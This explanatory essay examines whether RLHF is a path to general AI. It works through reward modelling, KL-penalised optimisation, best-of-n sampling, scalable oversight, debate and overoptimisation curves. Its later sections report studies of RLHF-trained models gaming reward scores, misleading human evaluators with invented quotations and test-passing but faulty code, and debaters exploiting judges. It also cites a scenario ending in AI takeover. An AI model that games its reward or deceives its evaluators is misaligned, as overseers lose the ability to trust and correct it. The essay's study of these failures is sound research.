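# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a path to general AI, or does it hide a flaw in language model architecture?

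## What RLHF does, and what the two views claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which one they would pick, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all trained with some version of it.

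Some researchers hold the path view, that further training on feedback from people or automatic checks is a productive route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Others hold the detour view, that feedback training hides faults in the architecture of language models without fixing them. Architecture here means the structure of the network and its way of generating output. Judging between the two views requires a fairly exact idea of what RLHF changes in a model and what it leaves unchanged.

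### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model small enough for a home computer, gives a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. Nearly all language models use a network descended from the transformer, a 2017 design in which each position in a text draws information from other positions through an operation called attention.

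Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the network text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the text is the right answer (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual quantity of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

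Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Lambert gives the example of the unfinished prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

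Supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, applies the same next-token training to a much smaller set of examples, in which prompts are paired with the answers a good assistant would give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 training prompts and about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model that made the recipe standard. The stage after that is preference training, which includes RLHF and its close variants, all of which learn from judgements of which answer is better. Developers add this stage because people can often tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not write a rule for the difference.

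### One prompt, two answers

Another of Lambert's examples is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers. In answer A, the Apollo program culminated in a successful landing in 1969, and astronauts collected samples from the surface. In answer B, people built a special rocket, and two astronauts landed, walked around and came home to tell everyone what they saw. Both answers are accurate, but a labeller with the child in mind picks B.

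A single choice covers a single pair, and training needs a score for any answer to any prompt. The reward model supplies it. In InstructGPT this was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed, so that it put out one number, r, in place of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(labeller prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

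If the two answers score equally, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers B is 50%. If B scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices more probable, by minimising a loss. When the labeller chose B, the loss is −ln σ(r(B) − r(A)). If the untrained network scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.1, it gives that choice a 40% chance, for a loss of 0.91. Once training has put B two points above A, the loss is 0.13. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts.

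The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Because a score has no meaning on its own, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they set at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations. A high reward therefore means that these labellers would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is correct. Preferences also varied between labellers, any two of whom agreed about 73% of the time.

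Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, in this case) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The episode ends there. A game-playing program acts in an environment that changes with each move, whereas RLHF of this kind has only a list of prompts and a learned score. The quantity that training tries to raise is

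r(x, y) − β × ln[ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ]

averaged over prompts x and answers y. Here π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began, and β is a number that the developer chooses. The second term is the KL penalty. If training has made answer B twenty times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.3 off B's reward. Its job is to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

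OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT and GPT-3 share one architecture, so all of this change in behaviour came from training. It is less clear how much of the change was new ability. When the researchers added worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers in only 71% of comparisons, which suggests that part of its advantage came from getting GPT-3 to do what it already could.

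### The variants, and how developers combine them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance with much less trouble and cost.

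Another language model can write the preference labels by comparing responses in place of a person. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and much of what the field still calls human feedback now consists of these AI-written labels.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs that project, records that DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in the experimental version, R1-Zero, because it found that large-scale training may exploit their errors. RLVR and preference training are both forms of feedback training, but in RLVR nobody judges which of two answers is better.

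InstructGPT's three steps no longer describe how leading developers train their models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes supervised fine-tuning, then distillation (training a smaller model to match a larger one's token probabilities), then reinforcement learning on reward models, automatic verifiers and success at tasks, with RLHF as one component among several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, then distilling more than ten of them into one model. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) still went through one pass of DPO, between distillation and later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic discloses less. The training section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and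 crowd workers who do "preference selection". Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text it used in reinforcement learning.

Post-training methods vary. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) distinguishes pipelines that begin with a teacher model's worked answers from those that rely almost entirely on reinforcement learning, and notes that the latter inherit less from a teacher but depend more on the quality of their checks. Lambert judges that human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's central focus. Anyone who credits RLHF with what a 2026 model can do, or blames it for what the model cannot do, would first need to separate its effects from those of other training methods.

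### Four places for a fault

Suppose an assistant cites a journal article that does not exist. The cause could lie in any of four places.

1. The reward. Labellers may have preferred confident answers with references to honest ones without, in which case the reward model learned to score them that way.
2. The pretraining objective. Next-token training raises the probability of text that resembles its sources, and an invented citation resembles a real one very closely. Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3's bad habits down to this, and called the objective itself "misaligned".
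3. The architecture. The model produces the citation one token at a time, and perhaps a wrong surname early on commits it to a wrong title.
4. The use. Developers usually ship a model with its weights fixed, and it can take in only so much text at once, a limit called the context. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in May, so an article from June would have to reach it through the context.

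It is not always clear whether a limit comes from a model's architecture or from how the model is used. Muse Glimmer can process about 128,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V4 a million, and those limits depend partly on how each network handles attention. Meta restricted most of Muse Glimmer's layers to a window of 2,048 tokens to save memory. Fixed weights are more clearly a matter of use, because developers freeze them and nothing in a transformer prevents further updates, though constant updating might not work well.

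The objective and the architecture are also easy to confuse, because next-token training and token-by-token generation sound alike. RLHF changes the objective by replacing the next-token target with a score for the whole answer, but the model still generates one token at a time.

A rough way to tell the causes apart is to change one and hold the rest fixed. If a better reward removes a fault in an unchanged transformer, the architecture did not make that fault inevitable. If the fault survives every improvement to the reward, that is much weaker evidence that the architecture caused it, because the fault could equally come from pretraining or frozen weights, which also stayed the same.

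Much of the public argument skips this step. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* infers from language models' routine falsehoods that their models of the world are flawed or poorly grounded. That may well be right, but bad data or a bad objective would produce the same symptom. Pedersen's *Popping the AGI Bubble* does blame the architecture, repeating neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun's argument that sequential generation makes errors accumulate exponentially. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects only to the reward, complaining that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning because it optimizes a stand-in for human approval. Critics often cite such objections together as though each strengthened the others, but proof that labellers are easy to impress would not show that errors compound from token to token.

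### What each side has to show

The path view comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, preference training itself builds general ability, so a model becomes more intelligent as developers collect more judgements and optimise harder. If so, preference training alone should let a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. The InstructGPT paper concluded that human feedback is a promising way to align language models with what people intend, which is a claim about behaviour, not general ability. Lambert, who has spent years building models this way, holds that the base model limits what a model can do and that the later stages of training have served to reach that limit.

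The weak form of the first view is that RLHF is one stage in a productive line of feedback training. RLHF gave developers a working loop of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the weights, and RLVR uses the same loop with a better score. On this view, language models will keep gaining abilities as rewards improve, without a change of architecture. This could hold even if preference training taught the models nothing new. Lambert leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only draws out more of what the base model already had.

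The detour view combines two claims. The first is that RLHF hides a fault without curing it, as LeCun suggests when he says that RLHF reduces errors without removing their cause. The second is that the fault is architectural. A hidden fault that never reappeared under any conditions would be hard to distinguish from a cured one, so the first claim most naturally means that the fault should return where the training did not reach, such as on unfamiliar tasks or in much longer answers. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This partial improvement is consistent with either a hidden fault or an incomplete cure.

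A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might agree that RLHF patches over a fault but put the fault in the pretraining objective, which is close to what OpenAI's own researchers wrote in 2022. Someone else might think the transformer has hard limits that RLHF does not hide at all. Neither position is enough for the detour view, which requires both claims to be true of the same fault. Someone who holds the weak path view can easily accept the first claim, because plenty of useful engineering consists of correcting one stage's errors in the next. The two sides disagree about whether any serious fault will persist for as long as the model remains an autoregressive transformer, whatever the reward and the data.

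### Which AGI?

Voss admits that the title of his *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* depends on how AGI is defined. He defines it as a system that can "learn incrementally, in real time, by itself" to reliably do any cognitive task a competent human can, including discovering new knowledge. This definition suits the rival approach to AI that he favours. A model whose weights are frozen during use doesn't meet it, however good its answers are and whatever reward shaped them. Such a model can arguably learn in real time by reading a manual in its context, but it loses what it learned when the context is gone. The definition therefore nearly settles the question about RLHF on the basis of how models are used, before anyone examines RLHF itself.

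*Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article for IBM, uses a looser definition of general AI: machines that can think, learn and reason as well as humans. Either side could claim to be right under this definition, since it specifies neither a test nor a way of learning. Brodsky also reports a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that deep learning alone would produce general AI. Their doubt is far broader than the detour view's, and it would also count against most proposed replacements for the transformer, because those are neural networks.

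A third standard keeps one part of Voss's description, competence at any cognitive desk job, but drops the requirement that the machine teach itself. A model could then qualify even if its developer had to retrain it every few months. This standard leaves open whether feedback training can produce general AI. The training might bring a transformer to that level, or gains might stop at some kind of work that no reward improves, and we can only find out which by measuring.

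## How preference training changes the probabilities of answers

Algebra can settle part of the dispute without experiments. The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution, a formula for the probability that a perfectly trained model would give to each possible answer. The formula proves that training can only redistribute probability among answers the model could already give, but those include answers so unlikely that the model would almost never have given them before training.

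### The exact solution

For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average reward of answers drawn from π − β × KL(π, π₀)

As before, π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model and β the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] over answers y drawn from π. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

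The trick is to write the reward as a logarithm too. Since r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one average:

J(π) = −β × average of ln[ π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The product in the denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1 over all answers. Call the actual sum Z, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the rewards and the starting model, so J is highest when π equals π* and the second term is zero. Any other model scores lower by β times its KL distance from π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states. If training reaches this maximum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

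Suppose the starting model answers a maths question correctly 1% of the time, the correct answer earns 1 point, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. The correct answer's weight is 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and the wrong answers' combined weight is 0.99. The correct answer's probability therefore rises from 0.01 to 1.48/2.47, or about 0.60. The penalty keeps it from rising further. At 0.60, the KL distance is 2.09, so the penalty is 0.42 points and the net score is 0.18. A model that was always right would earn the full point, but its penalty would be 0.92, leaving a net score of 0.08.

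Now suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. The same multiplication raises it to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. Raising it to one half would require exp(1/β) to be 10¹², which means a β of about 0.036.

The formula also covers DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, solves the formula for the reward: r(y) = β ln[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the Z term cancels and DPO needs no reward model.

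### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The rule updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by a factor for how well it fits the evidence, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor for the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the maths example, the prior odds on the correct answer are 1 to 99, the evidence favours it by 148 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 3 to 2. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole sequence of states that an agent passes through, rather than only for single replies.

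On this reading, the penalty keeps the best policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that nobody wants a model with only one reply, however good. They note that researchers who trained on reward alone had seen text lose fluency or variety in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

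They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame altogether, since matching a target distribution works without it, while reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term. The claim about the KL term has held up less well. Some later developers of reasoning models advocate dropping the KL penalty as too conservative, though a loss of variety remains a common complaint about models trained on checked answers.

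The posterior may also lie outside what a network can represent, in which case training can only approximate it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. In a run stopped this way, the stopping point matters more than β, and the model may never get near the posterior.

### Picking the best of several answers

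Best-of-n sampling, a cruder method, reaches similar probabilities without changing the model's weights. The starting model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The model learns nothing from this process, so it is a useful baseline for RLHF.

Rank the possible answers by reward, and let u be the share of the starting model's output that scores no higher than a given answer. Picking the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by roughly n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor is the KL distance from the starting model:

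ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 samples the distance is 1.84, and for 1,000 it is only 5.91. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples one takes. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of distance.

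In the maths example, the best of 91 samples is correct about 60% of the time. Because all the wrong answers tie, the resulting probabilities match those of ideal RLHF at a β of 0.2. One attempt by the trained model is therefore as likely to be correct as the best of 91 attempts by the original model. The formula gives a distance of 3.52, well above the true 2.09.

### The argument for the detour view

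In the solution, each answer's old probability is multiplied by the other terms, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had in the starting model.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this for rewards that are either 1 or 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the starting model conditioned on the answer being correct. In the paper's toy case, three correct answers start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones start with 0.25 each. In the limit, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their relative proportions, and the wrong ones have zero. A supporter of the detour view could fairly argue that feedback training filters the answers the starting model could already give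 and cannot add new ones.

Even if that is right, it is an argument about the starting model's probabilities, which would be different if the same transformer were pretrained on more mathematics. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining, which in Bayesian terms changes the prior, tends to work better than saving it for fine-tuning.

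### Rare answers

The filter argument also proves less about training than it appears to. A language model converts its raw scores for tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero for a finite score. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that every finite answer the generation rules allow therefore has a nonzero probability. Strictly speaking, the starting model can already produce a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its output. The debate should therefore be about answers that are possible but too rare to turn up in practice.

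The formula does not keep such answers rare. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, tested a β of 0.04, once the setting in a training library called TRL. It described this as a strong penalty that delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy by keeping the model too close to its base. With a one-point reward, a β of 0.04 would in theory raise the probability of the one-in-a-trillion answer to about 7%. The comparison is loose because the algorithm in those runs rescales rewards, but it shows that a β near 0.036 is not unusual.

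The main obstacle is sampling, because the algorithm learns only from answers the model writes. A model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this, called the base model barrier, for a simplified autoregressive model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. If the reward depends only on the finished response, then in the worst case, the number of reward checks needed to improve on prompts where the base model does no better than chance grows exponentially with the response's length. No algorithm limited to the same information can avoid this. This result supports the detour view more strongly than the closed-form solution does, though a worst case in a simplified model may have little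 bearing on ordinary problems in a large network.

Developers can also train in rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one. At a β of 0.2, each ideal round multiplies the odds on the correct answer by 148, so six rounds would raise its probability from one in a trillion to 91%. Wu and colleagues tested models from ProRL, a training programme that periodically resets the reference model. But two rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with half the β. Resets let a model move further from its base, but they do not help with a correct answer that is never sampled in any round.

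### Shared weights and short steps

The derivation treats each prompt separately, as though training could change the probability of one answer without affecting anything else. *Direct Preference Optimization* states this assumption explicitly when it says the solution holds for a "general non-parametric policy class". But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) tried a more selective KL penalty and found that it could not work without some loss, because training on some sequences altered others.

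Training on other prompts changes the model's weights, and can therefore make an answer more or less probable even if that answer was never sampled or rewarded. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a 0/1 reward, ideal reweighting never lowers the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In the trained models they tested, however, the questions the models could no longer solve outnumbered those they could newly solve.

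Dymetman's explanation is that a network usually cannot represent the ideal solution, so training produces an imperfect one. He compares two such candidates in his toy case. One is 93% correct and spreads its answers almost as the ideal would, while the other is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the second scores higher. Lowering β therefore tends to produce a model that repeats a few safe answers. Real training can evidently achieve less than the formula predicts, and there is no reason to treat the formula as an upper limit either.

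The probability of a whole answer can also mislead because it can be tiny even when no single step is difficult. If a solution has forty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the chance of getting all forty right is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If a checker rewards each correct step with one point and β is 0.2, the ideal result of training raises each step from 50% to 99.3%, and the complete answer to 76%. This is still reweighting by the same formula, but it is also capability expansion, because the model can now find a solution that its starting version would not have found in any practical number of attempts.

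Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the corresponding result for their simplified model. When the reward covers every partial response, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to length and depends on how likely the base model is to choose each next token correctly. This requires a way to check after every token whether the response is still on course, which few real tasks have. Training on shorter problems might help in a similar way. A model that is right half the time at each step solves a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts, often enough to learn from, and because the weights are shared, the improved steps might carry over to longer problems.

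### What remains for experiments

With a fixed starting model, a fixed β and one score per answer, ideal training can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. In the maths example, that limit is 148. Training also cannot directly reinforce an answer that never appears in its samples. Both limits count most against the strong path view, because InstructGPT-style RLHF scores only whole answers and gives no separate credit for a good step in a bad answer.

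No derivation of this kind can settle whether a real network transfers what it learns on short problems to long ones. Testing this is hard because a run of failures is weak evidence of how rare success is. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700. In the ideal case, a single round at a β of 0.2 would raise an answer just under that limit to about 5%, while a one-in-a-trillion answer would still be too rare to observe. An experimenter could not distinguish these two cases from the 8,192 failures.

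The formula also doesn't show whether the reward is worth maximising. If labellers score a fluent wrong answer one point above a correct one, ideal training at the same β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by the same factor of 148.

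## How far human judgement can carry training

Labellers who mistake fluency for accuracy will train a model to be fluent. But labellers can also train a model to do things they could not do themselves, if the results are easier to judge than to produce. The strong path view depends on this. Few people could work out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Someone who could never write a good short story can often tell which of two stories is better.

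Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of hard questions correctly, and a labeller approves 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If training keeps only the kinds of answer the labeller approves, the odds of a correct answer triple from 1:4 to 3:4, and accuracy rises to 43%, even if the labeller could not have answered any of the questions.

The result of the next round depends on why the labeller approved those wrong answers. If their attention lapsed, a second look triples the odds of a correct answer again, raising accuracy to 69%, and a third look raises it to 87%. If they held a false belief, they will approve the same answers every time, and accuracy will stay at 43% however long training continues.

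### Two plans that depend on judges

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks too complex for a person to judge alone. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, people train the first agent, A₀, with human feedback alone. They then use A₀'s help to judge a second agent, A₁, on harder tasks, then A₁'s help to judge A₂, and so on. For a large program, for example, one helper might write tests and another might look for security holes, and the person would weigh their reports without reading all the code.

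This plan works only if judging the work stays easier than doing it at every level, and if the judging can be divided into parts that the existing helpers can do well. The helpers' mistakes must also differ from the person's. If A₀ has learned the labeller's false belief, its help in judging A₁'s answers will not expose the ones that depend on that belief.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a developer using human feedback to train one powerful network on many difficult tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and game play. She calls this the most straightforward way she can imagine to reach transformative AI with very little innovation in technique. By transformative AI, she means AI that changes the world through an explosion in science and technology. Her scenario is close to the strong form of the view that human feedback is a path to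 general AI.

Her full title, though, warns that this path "likely leads to AI takeover". The scenario needs judges who recognise good results often enough to make the model highly competent, even if they cannot tell an honest good result from one designed to impress them. A model trained by such judges could become very capable while also learning what they fail to notice.

### Karpathy and AlphaGo

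In August 2024, Karpathy objected to RLHF by comparing it with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo learned from winning and losing games, whereas under RLHF it would have learned from people's opinions of which board positions looked better. Karpathy did not expect that to produce a strong Go player. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, he calls the reward model "just a vibe check" and adds that developers cannot run RLHF for long, because the language model soon learns to game the score.

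Labellers can be wrong about which answer is good, and a reward model can wrongly predict which answer labellers would pick. Collecting more labels from the same people reduces only the second kind of error.

The comparison is also a little unfair to RLHF. Judging a mid-game Go position is nearly as hard as playing well from it, so Go hardly has the gap in difficulty that exists between judging text and writing it. Karpathy's own examples of language tasks with no objective reward include summarising an article and telling a joke, and ordinary readers are reasonably good at judging both. For mathematics and code, developers have since used RLVR to avoid relying on human judgement.

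### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested Karpathy's worry on people. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one to general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model if its code passed the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer.

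They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
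| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the models were trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators judged their answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the student evaluators ran. In one case, the RLHF-trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's hidden tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests. If the labeller in the example above approved 48% of wrong answers instead of 30%, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by less than 2 instead of by 3.

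These figures need a large correction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. On those questions, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so the model could improve its score only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward setting with a newer model, full passages for both the model and the scorer, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose during RLHF from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

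The critics reran only that setting and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but given their result, Wen and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a scorer cannot see the facts. In a control consistent with this reading, Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the model's remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

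However, people can have the facts available and still see only some of them. The human readers had the passage in front of them, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish in three minutes.

### Help for the judges

One remedy is to have AI systems help people find the facts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early success in which evaluators who saw a model's critique of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. But model critics can also invent flaws. Larger models make better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, according to earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), so it is unclear whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models grow.

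Simply letting people consult a model has given disappointing results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that a person working with a model beat either one alone on two standard tests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried to repeat this in subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Its second study recruited more committed people and gave them extended time to check claims online, but neither of its two studies found an overall advantage for the assisted groups. An advantage was hard to achieve because the model was already very accurate without human help.

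Debate has done better. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when an opponent has a reason to point it out. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

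In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two statements on obscure scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. The whole study had 507 participants, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028), whereas consultancy left it at roughly 50%. Judges were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate. A vote among several judges, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3% accuracy.

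Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise they report, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0, so it provides no evidence for that claim. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

A trial of this sort measures how well judges do against debaters that have not been trained to beat them, but training would reward debaters for beating them. Carro and colleagues cite two attempts at such training from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge and improved their mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate produced less gaming of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward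 Stronger Models* summarises results across four oversight games that are less encouraging for recursive schemes. Debate did best for a given gap in strength between overseer and overseen, but the success rate of every method fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### The curves of overoptimisation

Even when human judgements improve, the reward model trained on them makes errors of its own. Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers at every stage of training, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy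 and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let R be the improvement in gold score over the starting model, and let d be the square root of the KL distance from it. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how readily optimisation improves true quality, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the earlier β, which stood for the size of the KL penalty.

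The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 point at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the formula gives a gain of zero, so quality is back where it started, although the chosen answers' proxy scores would be higher than ever.

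For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β × e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 points. A more robust reward model with β = 0.4 would move the peak to d = 4.5 and raise the gain there to 1.79 points. In both formulas, a smaller β gives a higher and later peak, and only β = 0 would remove the peak.

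Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) successfully fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality in those experiments.

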